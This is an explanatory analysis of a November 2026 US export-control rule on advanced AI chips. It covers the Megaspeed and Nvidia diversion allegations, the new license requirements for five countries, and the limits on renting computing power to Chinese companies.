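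Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a statement of December 23, 2025, responding to an earlier Bloomberg report, it said that BIS, Malaysia's investment ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence that it had transferred chips illegally (China Money Network). This is the company's own account of what the inspectors concluded. Such inspections may also be unreliable, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly filled warehouses with dummy servers for them, though nobody has publicly accused Megaspeed of doing the same. Even a reliable inspection would not show who was renting the chips.

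On November 15, 2026, Megaspeed told CNBC that Alice Huang had left the company on August 30, 2025. It said it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and that the reports' assertions were "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny. Her departure has no bearing on purchases Megaspeed made before she left. The Singaporean government says she downplayed her role, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

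China Money Network reports that Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for corporate fraud and for misleading its suppliers. The case is similar to the one against Aperia. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said it had not investigated Alice Huang over alleged ties to China.

The American investigation has since led to at least one criminal case. In December 2026, the Justice Department charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting Nvidia chips to China (Holt, 2026, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*). The charge makes the affair harder to dismiss as a press story, but it is unproven and came three weeks after the rule.

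### Nvidia's response

Nvidia says the allegations of diversion were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year" (in 2025), and that it has no reason to think anyone compromised national security or its secrets. Jensen Huang told Bloomberg at the end of October that the company's ties with Megaspeed were routine (EconoTimes). But in early November he acknowledged to the company an intimate relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia opened an investigation into him.

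Stanciuc reports that Nvidia's lawyer also told a White House official that Alice Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out, and that Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. The cutoff fits awkwardly with the first explanation, since a supplier that had found nothing wrong would have no obvious reason to drop one of its biggest customers in Asia. Nvidia may simply have been cautious. Bloomberg's finding of later imports suggests that Nvidia's decision to stop supplying Megaspeed was not enough to keep its chips from the company. It does not prove that the cutoff was a sham, because most buyers get Nvidia's chips inside servers from other manufacturers, and Megaspeed might have had orders in progress or found another seller.

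Nvidia and the server makers already had a financial interest in approving the buyers they were supposed to check. After the affair, critics could also point out that Nvidia's chief executive had been personally close to one of the buyer's executives. Under the new destination control, an official reviews many such sales instead of leaving the check to the companies.

Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia appointed its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. Trump publicly called for his return on November 22, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump added that Nvidia should continue to investigate its own compliance with export controls.

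Nvidia's board is still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The company has set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security risks, and is looking for a chief compliance officer, a new position. Lawmakers and state officials have been asking whether Nvidia got around the rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026).

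### Did Commerce mishandle the investigation?

Critics have also faulted the Commerce Department. On December 1, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, published a timeline titled *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*. If officials did limit the investigation, that would matter for the rule too, because the same department now decides who gets a license.

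The known sequence of events does not show whether officials interfered with the investigation. BIS can investigate violations, but only the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes, so referring a serious case was a normal step. The referral also seems inconsistent with Megaspeed's claim that BIS inspectors had cleared it. But charges came about two years after Commerce opened its investigation in late 2024, and Megaspeed kept importing chips during that time. Complex export cases can take that long without anyone obstructing them. To show interference, critics would need evidence of what officials ordered investigators to do or not to do.

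BIS did not use its press release on the rule to answer any of this. The release doesn't mention Megaspeed, Nvidia or the investigation.

### How much did the scandal matter?

The scandal can't have produced the rule, because the press reported the remote-access draft two months before the New York Times published its allegations. Officials are also unlikely to have devised 132 pages of regulation in the eighteen days between that article and the rule's release.

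But the existence of a draft doesn't explain why the release came in November. Commerce had failed to issue one draft in 2025 and had withdrawn another within days in March 2026, so in August there was no strong reason to expect the third to succeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security attributes the rule to rapid advances in cloud computing, which have made it easier to use American chips remotely. But that would have been almost as good a reason for such a rule in 2025, because ByteDance had been using a data center in Malaysia since 2022.

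Several journalists have attributed the rule's release to the scandal. The Wall Street Journal called the rule the "latest sign" of the scandal's influence on the administration's policies, in a passage that Political Wire reprinted. CBS News reported that Huang's exit had heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. Before the release, The Information observed that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. Commerce had been accused of being soft on chip smuggling, so it had an obvious motive to publish a strict rule that it had already drafted.

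The scandal may also have weakened the opposition. Nvidia had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, and its chief executive had publicly doubted that diversion was happening. BIS issued the November 2026 rule and put it into effect during the eleven days when he was out of office and Nvidia was explaining its dealings with Megaspeed. That would have been a bad time for the company to lobby against controls on Singapore and Malaysia. This part of the explanation is speculative, and Nvidia may not have tried to lobby.

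If Chinese companies were already rushing to rent chips before the rule arrived, though, Commerce had a separate reason to hurry, because each week of delay would have let them sign more contracts. Commerce had also planned to consult industry as early as September, which suggests that it hoped to finish within months. I think some version of the rule was likely by early 2027 even without the scandal. But there was a fair chance that the White House or the industry would have stopped it, as they had before, and the scandal made that much harder.

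The Megaspeed case's effect on the rule's content is harder to find. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that had sites in Malaysia, and the rule covers both countries, but the 2025 draft already named Malaysia and the reports of August 2026 already named Singapore. The remote-access control would apply to a company that rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, as critics suspect Megaspeed of doing, but it would apply equally to the arrangements that INF Tech and ByteDance made with other companies. Indonesia and Brazil are the main additions that have no known precedent in the drafts, and nothing in the public allegations about Megaspeed explains why Brazil was added.

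The rule also does not look like a punishment for Nvidia. Trump called Huang a "Great Patriot" a week after the rule came out and welcomed him back, but the administration left the rule in force.

The scandal may have had more influence on who controlled the rule. Commerce wrote the July 2025 and March 2026 drafts, and the reports from August and November 12 still describe the remote-access rule as Commerce's project. Yet BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the final text. Agencies often consult one another on export controls, but it is odd for one to announce that others wrote its rule. The White House may have taken over because it no longer trusted Commerce with the subject, or Commerce may have wanted companies to know whom to blame. In either case, companies that want changes before the comment period ends in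 January will probably have to persuade officials outside Commerce too.

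## Which chip shipments to Southeast Asia now need a license?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to send covered chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies with data centers in those countries can still receive chips without a license if the supplier reports the shipments. An older license requirement applies to Vietnam, and the Philippines has no country-based requirement.

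### What the destination control covers

The destination control applies to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies to related software and technology. In the EAR, "technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use an item, so a company could need a license to email certain chip-design files to an engineer in Penang.

The control covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A shipment from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia counts as a reexport. An in-country transfer can happen without the chips moving. For example, a Thai company makes one if it sells a rack of servers to another Thai company and leaves the rack in place. Putting chips to a new use can also count as an in-country transfer.

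The control also affects chips that arrived before it existed. A company in one of the five countries does not need a license to keep using servers it already owns. But if it bought them without a license in 2024, it now needs one to sell them, unless the buyer is American.

The destination control adds to the older requirements. Shipments to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary already needed a license under the headquarters test and still do. A shipment that passes the destination control may still need a license under the remote-access control, depending on the data center's customers.

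### The exclusion for American companies

No license is needed if the "ultimate consignee" or "end user" is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent company there, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). The ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the party that receives and uses them. Freight forwarders and other intermediaries don't count as either, so a supplier can't qualify for the exemption by sending servers through an American logistics company's warehouse in Singapore.

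The reference to the ultimate parent matters because cloud companies usually import servers through a local subsidiary. The exclusion should also cover American companies that rent data center space. In many data centers, the landlord supplies power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers. An American tenant would be the end user of its servers even if a Malaysian company owned the building.

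The answer is less clear if a Malaysian operator buys servers and rents all of their computing power to an American customer. The customer is the end user in the everyday sense, but BIS reasoned in its 2009 opinion on cloud computing that such a customer receives only the results of calculations. On that reasoning, the customer never receives the chips, so the operator is the end user and needs a license. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise an operator could avoid the license requirement by signing up an American customer and then replacing that customer.

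When a company's headquarters and ultimate parent are in different countries, either one can qualify it for the exclusion, as EconoTimes describes it. A Japanese group might therefore be able to use the exclusion through a subsidiary headquartered in California. A Chinese group could not, because the older headquarters test would still require a license for any subsidiary with a Chinese ultimate parent.

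The exclusion also depends on reporting. Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, so the American recipient can't satisfy the requirement by keeping its own records. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer that sells servers to an American company's site in Malaysia has to report the sale to the US government, even if the servers never enter the United States. If the manufacturer doesn't meet the reporting requirements, the exclusion no longer applies and it has shipped without the required license.

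BIS does not review these shipments in advance, so it learns of them mainly through the reports. The reports could help investigators later if, for instance, chips that a supplier reported as going to an American company's data center turned up in China.

Treating American recipients as safer has some basis. In the main diversion cases involving Southeast Asia, prosecutors accuse companies in the region, not the local subsidiaries of American cloud companies, of posing as the end users. However, two of the three defendants in the Super Micro case worked for an American supplier, and BIS relies on suppliers to report accurately under the exclusion.

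The exclusion does not transfer to the chips' next owner. An American company that replaces its servers after four years needs a license to sell the old ones to an Indonesian buyer.

### License applications and exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review license applications for the five countries case by case, according to EconoTimes. This is plausible but not certain, because in the rule's list of changes BIS mentions case-by-case review for the remote-access control but gives no review standard for the five countries. EconoTimes may have applied the remote-access standard to both controls.

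If EconoTimes is right, Malaysian buyers formally face the same standard as some Chinese buyers of H200 chips. They may still find it easier to get chips, because officials can apply that standard very differently to different applications.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have been more predictable because it would have given each of the five countries a quota. Many companies disliked the quotas, but a developer could have seen how much computing power its country was due to receive. Under case-by-case review, officials could approve much more than the old quota or almost nothing.

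The supplier normally applies for the license but needs information from the buyer. The Commerce Department shares applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which can recommend approval, conditions or refusal. The EAR call for a decision within 90 days, not counting time officials spend waiting for more information. A license may come with conditions, such as limits on who can use the chips.

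Some suppliers may instead be able to use a license exception, which lets them ship without applying for a license. Their shipments are still subject to the license requirement, unlike those covered by the exclusion for American companies.

BIS created two relevant exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains. Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) allowed exports of certain advanced chips and computers, and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) was for companies that develop, make or store the chips. In the November 2026 rule, BIS kept ACM and removed several other exceptions, Morrison Foerster reports.

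Keeping the ACM exception makes sense because Southeast Asia has factories that package chips and assemble servers. Without it, a company might need a license each time it sent unfinished products to a Malaysian factory, even if the finished servers were going to Texas. But the exception is for manufacturing and storage, so operators can't use it to buy chips for their data centers.

### Goods already on their way

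The rule took effect three days after its release. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS included a 30-day clause for qualifying shipments already in transit. If the 30 days run from the effective date, the clause expires on December 19, 2026.

BIS has used similar clauses, known as savings clauses, in many earlier rules. They typically protect goods that were already aboard a ship, plane or truck under an actual order when the rule took effect and are delivered by the deadline. A signed contract is not normally enough. If this clause works the same way, a Thai company that had paid for servers still in a Taiwanese warehouse on November 19 needs a license to receive them.

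The 90-day period for data centers that already serve Chinese customers is part of the remote-access control and is separate from this clause.

### Three invented cases

The companies in these examples are invented. In each case, the servers come from a factory in Taiwan and contain Nvidia H100s, and no Chinese company owns or rents any of them.

**An American cloud company equips its own site in Johor, the Malaysian state closest to Singapore.** The company orders 1,000 servers for delivery to its Malaysian subsidiary. The destination control covers shipments to Malaysia, but the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in the United States, so this shipment needs no license if the supplier meets the reporting requirements. This holds even though the subsidiary is a Malaysian company under local law.

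**A Malaysian-owned operator buys the same 1,000 servers, from the same factory, for a nearby site.** The supplier needs a license because neither the operator nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Selling a 20 percent stake to an American investor would not change this, because the operator would still have no American parent. Before November 19, the supplier could have sent these servers without a license if it knew of no plan to divert them.

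**The Malaysian operator later passes the servers to another Malaysian firm.** This needs a new license even though the servers stay in Malaysia, because the original license covered only the sale to the operator. The operator is responsible for having the new license because it is making the transfer, and it would need one even if it had bought the servers before the rule existed. If the second firm's ultimate parent were American, the exclusion could apply instead, and the operator would have to handle the reporting.

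The third answer would change if the operator kept the servers and only rented out their computing power. Renting to a Malaysian firm doesn't transfer the chips, so it would not need a license under the destination control. If the customer were Chinese, the remote-access control could apply. At eight chips per server, the remote-access limit equals about 95 of these 1,000 servers.

### Why these five countries?

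In the rule's summary, BIS describes the five countries as having a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, but a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable." These claims differ because a country's risk can be above average and still be acceptable, particularly if most of its trade is legitimate.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not support either claim with country-by-country evidence, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). Its press release on the rule doesn't name the five countries. Officials may have intelligence they can't publish, but outsiders have to judge the choice of countries from court cases and press reports, which provide much stronger evidence for some countries than for others.

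For Singapore, the evidence includes the Aperia prosecutions and the investigation of Megaspeed. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed funneled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In the Aperia case, Singaporean prosecutors accuse buyers of lying about who would use the servers, the kind of deception a license review might catch.

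Malaysia was the next stop for the servers in the Aperia case. Since July 2025, it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country, EconoTimes reports. The trade ministry said in November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether chips imported into Malaysia had been re-exported, and whether this was lawful. EconoTimes names the importer as Speedmatrix. The checks don't show that any of the chips went to China, but they suggest that the ministry's earlier monitoring hadn't established whether the chips were still in Malaysia.

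Indonesian officials raided the offices of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Ang cites a Straits Times report that the officials found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests the chips were never installed there. This is suspicious, but the chips might have gone to a Megaspeed site in another country or never have left the supplier. In the other well-known Indonesian case, INF Tech rented Blackwell chips in Jakarta, which did not involve diversion.

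The public evidence on Thailand is thinner, consisting mainly of the unproven case against three men accused of trying to smuggle chips to China through the country. After the rule came out, Thai vice minister for commerce Kirida Bhaopichitr told CNBC that Thailand did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" of these goods to China and would examine data centers more closely. She did not say that such shipments had taken place.

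The Super Micro case is hard to assign to any of the four. Prosecutors say only that Company-1 was in Southeast Asia.

A high number of cases also doesn't prove a high rate of diversion. Singapore and Malaysia handle so many chips that they would probably have more cases than most countries even if their companies were no more likely to divert them. To compare risks, BIS would need to estimate what share of each country's chips was diverted. Still, Southeast Asian companies account for about 95 percent of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list of cases, and the region's share of worldwide chip purchases is surely far smaller.

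Brazil is the hardest choice to explain, since none of the major known diversion cases involves it. The Bureau of Industry and Security never explains why it grouped Brazil with four Southeast Asian countries, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The newsletter suggests the most likely reason is a data center that developers are building for TikTok at the port of Pecém, in northeastern Brazil.

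If that is the reason, the concern is about a Chinese company using chips in Brazil, not about anyone moving them to China. The other controls already cover most such cases. The headquarters test would require a license if ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, bought the chips itself, and the remote-access control could require one if a Brazilian company bought them and rented them to ByteDance.

But the remote-access control exempts recommendation systems, and TikTok's computers do a lot of their work recommending videos. BIS's summary of the rule doesn't include the same exemption for the destination control. By listing Brazil, officials may have gained the power to review a TikTok data center that they could not otherwise have stopped. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the known facts better than a smuggling problem for which there is no public evidence.

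### The rest of Southeast Asia

The November 2026 rule also restores license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns. BIS first required licenses for AI chips going to most of these countries in 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule replaced those requirements with a worldwide one.

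Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar have long been in Group D:1. The Philippines, Brunei and Timor-Leste have not been in any of the three groups.

| Countries | License requirement based on destination | Exclusion for American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | New in November 2026 | Yes, if the supplier meets the reporting requirements |
| Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar | Restored from before the AI Diffusion Rule | Not part of the new exclusion |
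| Philippines, Brunei, Timor-Leste | None | Not needed |

BIS says the exclusion for American companies applies to the five newly listed countries. An American cloud company might therefore be able to equip a data center in Malaysia without a license but need one for an identical data center in Vietnam. This could change if BIS moved Vietnam to another group.

The Philippines formally faces fewer license requirements than it did before the rule, because the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule ended the unenforced worldwide license requirement. A Philippine-owned company can buy covered chips without a license if it has no Chinese parent, doesn't rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and doesn't plan to pass the chips on unlawfully.

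That makes the Philippines an obvious place for smugglers to try next. They would need a plausible buyer there, and sudden large orders from a country with few big data centers would attract attention. But they would not need US officials to approve a license.

### How the Commerce Secretary can add countries

The Commerce Secretary can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but doesn't need the agreement of either. The Defense and Energy Departments have no role in this step, although they help review license applications.

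This power may not make adding countries much faster, because BIS added the first five with three days' notice. But it lets the Secretary respond to a new smuggling route without rewriting the rest of the rule, and it gives governments outside the list a reason to check their chip imports before US officials ask about them.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. This is a more serious accusation than saying a country has a high risk of diversion, since smugglers can use a country whose government is trying to stop them. The possible consequences are also more serious, including restrictions on imports from the country, new license requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the US export control system, which could make it harder to buy other American technology. BIS could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily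 ban exports to them.

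## When does renting computing power to a Chinese company need a license?

Since November 19, 2026, a data center outside the United States has generally needed a US license before it starts renting Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, equivalent to about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. A supplier that knows covered chips are going to such a data center needs a license to ship them. Smaller rentals don't need a license, and neither do rentals used only for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Data centers that were already over the limit have until about February 17, 2027, to get a license.

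This remote-access control is section 744.24 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release that the aim is to align remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. The alignment is only partial, because a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia needs a license to buy a single covered chip but can rent several hundred without one.

### Where the data center is, and who the customer is

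The control covers data centers "wherever located," so the same test applies to a site in Norway or Dubai as to one in Malaysia. Johnson mistakenly places the data centers in embargoed countries, which makes the control look almost pointless because covered chips already needed a license to go there.

However, the control does not seem to cover data centers in the United States. The license requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and delivering servers to Virginia is none of these. BIS also refers to "overseas data centers" in the rule's summary. A Chinese company can apparently still rent thousands of H100s in Virginia, subject to the older limits on work for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. BIS may be less worried about those rentals because American investigators can easily get the operator's records.

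The customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same goes for Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5. The place of incorporation doesn't matter. Alibaba is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Hangzhou, so its subsidiaries everywhere are covered. The nationality of a company's founders doesn't matter either. A startup that Chinese citizens run from Singapore is not covered if its headquarters really are in Singapore and it has no Chinese parent. On a plain reading, the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker is covered, because its own headquarters are in China.

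The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. A Chinese investor with a 15 percent stake does not make a Singaporean company Chinese for the license requirement, but a data center should know about the stake and ask whether the investor controls the company in some other way.

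The control also covers indirect access and computing that a data center supplies "to or for" a Chinese company. It therefore still applies if a Beijing developer has a Singaporean reseller sign the contract, or if the developer's own engineers never log in. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives the example of a cloud reseller that trains models on a Chinese firm's behalf.

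### What the supplier has to know

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data center that provides this much computing power to Chinese companies. As elsewhere in the EAR, a supplier can't avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction.

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 2,000 servers to an operator in Japan. The manufacturer clearly has knowledge if the operator has told it that ByteDance will rent most of them. It doesn't if the operator expects to serve Japanese banks and has contracts to support this, even if the operator changes its plans a year later. Cases in between are harder, such as a young company with no visible customers that orders far more servers than its home market could use while the press reports that a Chinese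 developer is looking for capacity nearby. A cautious manufacturer would ask who the customers are and keep the answer on file, though determining whether the answer can be trusted is a problem for enforcement.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

The limit is in aggregate TPP, which is a simple sum. Even before the rule, the EAR told license applicants to add up the TPP of each chip, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The number of chips that reaches the limit is therefore 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of one chip. These are the results for three Nvidia chips, using published specifications for dense 8-bit calculations:

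| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips equal to 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 333 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 5,068 |

The H200 reaches the limit at the same number of chips as the H100. TechPowerUp gives rounder figures of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s.

Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips, which include the B200, in ordinary servers and in racks of 72. Fast links join all 72 chips in a rack, according to SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*. Four racks stay under the limit, but a fifth exceeds it. A system with 333 B200s would cost about $23 million at the roughly $70,000 per chip implied by ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

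The H20 figure is mostly hypothetical, because the H20 is probably not a covered chip. Nvidia designed it for China in 2023 to fall just below the thresholds for 3A090. A chip with a TPP below 2,400 is covered only if its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters is at least 3.2, and the H20's ratio is about 2.9. BIS restricted shipments of the H20 to China in April 2025 through a letter to Nvidia, without changing the thresholds. Unless BIS has covered the chip in the new control some other way, a data center in Malaysia could rent out any number of H20s to a Chinese company, though few would want to, since faster chips are available outside China.

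These limits are far below the computing power that the largest AI developers use. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips. A cluster of that size built with B200s would have at least 300 times the computing power that the rule allows without a license. ByteDance's plan for 36,000 B200s in Malaysia comes to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit.

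But 758 H100s are still useful for training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP and slower links between chips. A company at the limit could repeat that run in about five months. By late 2026, developers were training their leading models on far more computing power, so the resulting model would not have been competitive. The same chips would still be enough for many research experiments and for adapting existing models to particular tasks.

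The limit applies to capacity, and there is no mention of duration in the published accounts. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a weekend would exceed the limit, but one that rented 700 for three years would not, even though the longer rental supplies far more computing.

### What counts toward the limit

The control depends on how much computing power the Chinese customers can access, so chips that nobody in China can use should not count. TechPowerUp describes aggregate TPP as the sum of every accelerator in the facility, but that can't be the whole test. If it were, a data center with 10,000 H100s would need a license to rent one of them to a Chinese company.

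That is easy to apply when a customer rents particular machines. But cloud companies often assign each job to whichever machines are free, so a customer that uses 100 chips at a time might have access to thousands over a month. An operator would naturally count the 100, but BIS could argue for a larger number if the contract lets the customer expand at will. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would also make the count easier to prove.

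BIS is less clear about what happens when a data center has several Chinese customers. Suppose two unrelated companies from Shenzhen each rent 500 H100s, so that each is under the limit but their total is over it. In the rule's summary, BIS refers to supplying computing power to "companies," but in its list of changes it refers to access for "an entity." A careful operator would add the two together until BIS explains what it means. The total is also the better measure of how much computing power Chinese companies are getting from one site. But a per-customer limit would be closer to the stated purpose of stopping them from training advanced models, since two competitors are unlikely to share a training run.

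BIS also adds together the computing power customers can use at "linked data centers." Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data over a network. If BIS counted each facility separately, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings, connect them with fiber-optic cable and rent them to one customer as a single cluster. Such a design would not be unusual. According to Shilov, the largest clusters have outgrown single data centers because of limits on power and cooling, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions.

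The definition could cover much more than clusters of this kind. A large cloud company connects nearly all its data centers to some degree, moves customers' jobs between them and keeps backup copies of data at more than one site. Its sites in Singapore, Tokyo and Frankfurt might all be linked in BIS's sense, and its Chinese customers at all of them would then share one limit of 758 H100s. But the phrase "as a unified whole" might exclude sites that only exchange backups. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

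A Chinese company might also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. As long as their sites aren't linked, every rental is under the limit. The company would struggle to train one large model across ten data centers with ordinary internet connections between them, but it could run ten separate experiments or serve many users. If the company connected the sites itself, BIS might consider them linked data centers, though each operator could reply that it knew nothing about the others.

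### Changes after the chips arrive

A data center can become subject to the license requirement without receiving new chips. If it starts providing Chinese companies with more than the permitted amount of computing power after its chips are delivered, the owner, operator or "other party making the transfer" must obtain a license.

Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. For example, a Korean operator that bought used H100s from a local university would need a US license to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, even if it had never dealt with Nvidia or any American exporter. BIS's description of the rule does not limit the requirement to chips delivered after November 2026, so chips from 2023 appear to be covered.

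A customer's ownership can also change while its rental contract stays the same. If a Chinese group buys a Singaporean startup that already rents 2,000 H100s, the startup's ultimate parent is now in China. The data center would then be providing more computing power to a Chinese-owned company than it can without a license, even though the machines and the people using them are the same. Operators will probably want contracts that require customers to report a change of ownership.

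BIS has also closed off the de minimis exemption for the remote-access control. That exemption normally lets a foreign-made product fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 percent. The remote-access control applies to covered American chips in a foreign-made machine, however small their share of its value. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. It probably affects few ordinary AI servers, because the chips account for so much of their price and the foreign direct product rule already covers most of the chips wherever they are made. It mainly prevents manufacturers from designing systems to qualify for the exemption.

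The one gap in the control's list of products is separately shipped high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. The omission is sensible, since nobody can rent out memory chips to train a model without a processor.

### The exclusion for recommendation systems

Chinese companies can use any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems" without triggering the license requirement. These programs choose the next video on TikTok or suggest products on a shopping site. BIS says they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses.

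To qualify for the exclusion, the access must be exclusively for recommender systems, and it is subject to reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). TechPowerUp adds that anything generating text, images, video or code doesn't qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exclusion depends on what the customer runs and on someone checking it.

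The "exclusively" requirement could be hard to meet. A company that rents 5,000 H100s to recommend videos would have idle chips overnight, when fewer people watch, and would like to use them. If it trains a chatbot on them, the access is no longer exclusively for recommendations. Renting a separate block of 500 H100s for the chatbot would be safer. EconoTimes describes the exclusion as applying to the access itself, so the 500 should count toward the limit and the 5,000 should not. An operator would still want BIS to confirm this before relying on it.

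Recommender systems are also becoming harder to tell apart from generative AI. Older systems mostly score a list of videos and pick the best, but some newer ones work much like a language model, taking a user's viewing history as a sequence and generating the code number of the video to show next. Such a system should probably qualify because it outputs a number rather than text or video, but its developers would gain experience with the methods and hardware they would use to train a chatbot.

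Other companies use language models to summarize captions and comments for the recommender, which involves generating text even if no user sees it. An advertising system looks like a recommender if it chooses between existing ads, but not if it writes a new ad for each viewer. I expect BIS to accept systems that only produce a ranking or a choice, and to reject those that rely heavily on a general-purpose model. It has good reason to be strict, because a company could otherwise describe a large language model as part of its recommender and train it without a license.

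Companies such as ByteDance can therefore keep renting large amounts of computing power in Southeast Asia for recommendations if the reporting requirements are met, but their large rentals for chatbots and research need licenses.

### How officials will judge applications

BIS will review applications case by case, including applications to put H200s in an independent company's data center and rent them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. On paper, this is more generous than the presumption of denial for selling the same chips to that subsidiary.

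The more generous standard for rentals has some logic. Officials can attach conditions to a rental license, such as a list of permitted uses or a duty to keep records, and the operator can cut off a customer that breaks them, whereas a company that owns the chips can move them. But the standard's value depends on how officials apply it, and BIS says the restrictions will "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips to train advanced models. An application from a Chinese AI developer for a large training cluster therefore looks unlikely to succeed. A Chinese airline that wants 1,000 H100s to plan its routes would have a better chance, although it would have to persuade officials that it won't pass the access on.

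### The 90 days for existing rentals

A data center that was already providing more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies before November 19 must get a license within 90 days of that date, by February 17, 2027, to continue.

Operators must have a license by the deadline, not just apply by then. Officials can take 90 days or more to decide, so an operator that applied on the first day might get an answer just in time, but one that waited until January probably won't. BIS has not promised that operators with pending applications may keep serving customers after the deadline, so some will have to choose between suspending a customer and risking a violation.

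The period covers services that a data center was already providing. A contract signed in October for machines that had not yet started running does not seem to qualify, so it matters how much of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was running by November 19. The period also does not help an operator that wants more chips for an existing Chinese customer, because a supplier that knows about the customer needs a license for the new shipment immediately.

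BIS says operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions," but it does not say that continuing to rent out the chips would itself be a violation. One possible reason is that BIS regulates exports, reexports and transfers, and an unchanged rental is hard to classify as any of these. Taking on a new Chinese customer changes the use of a data center's chips, which can count as a transfer, but serving the same customer with the same chips does not change their use. BIS may therefore have less power to penalize the existing rental than to stop the operator from buying more chips. The threat of losing access to new chips could be enough to make a company comply if it needs new Nvidia hardware every year or two.

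It is also unclear how the 90-day deadline interacts with the exclusion for recommender systems, an issue that Morrison Foerster singles out. BIS states the exclusion immediately after the deadline, which suggests that the exclusion covers existing rentals too. If so, an operator that has only rented chips to ByteDance for recommending videos needs no license by February but must still meet the reporting requirements.

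### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Lawyers had generally assumed that, before November 2026, it was legal to rent covered chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work. BIS has cast some doubt on this. Morrison Foerster says the agency makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier AI data centers that Chinese companies used remotely.

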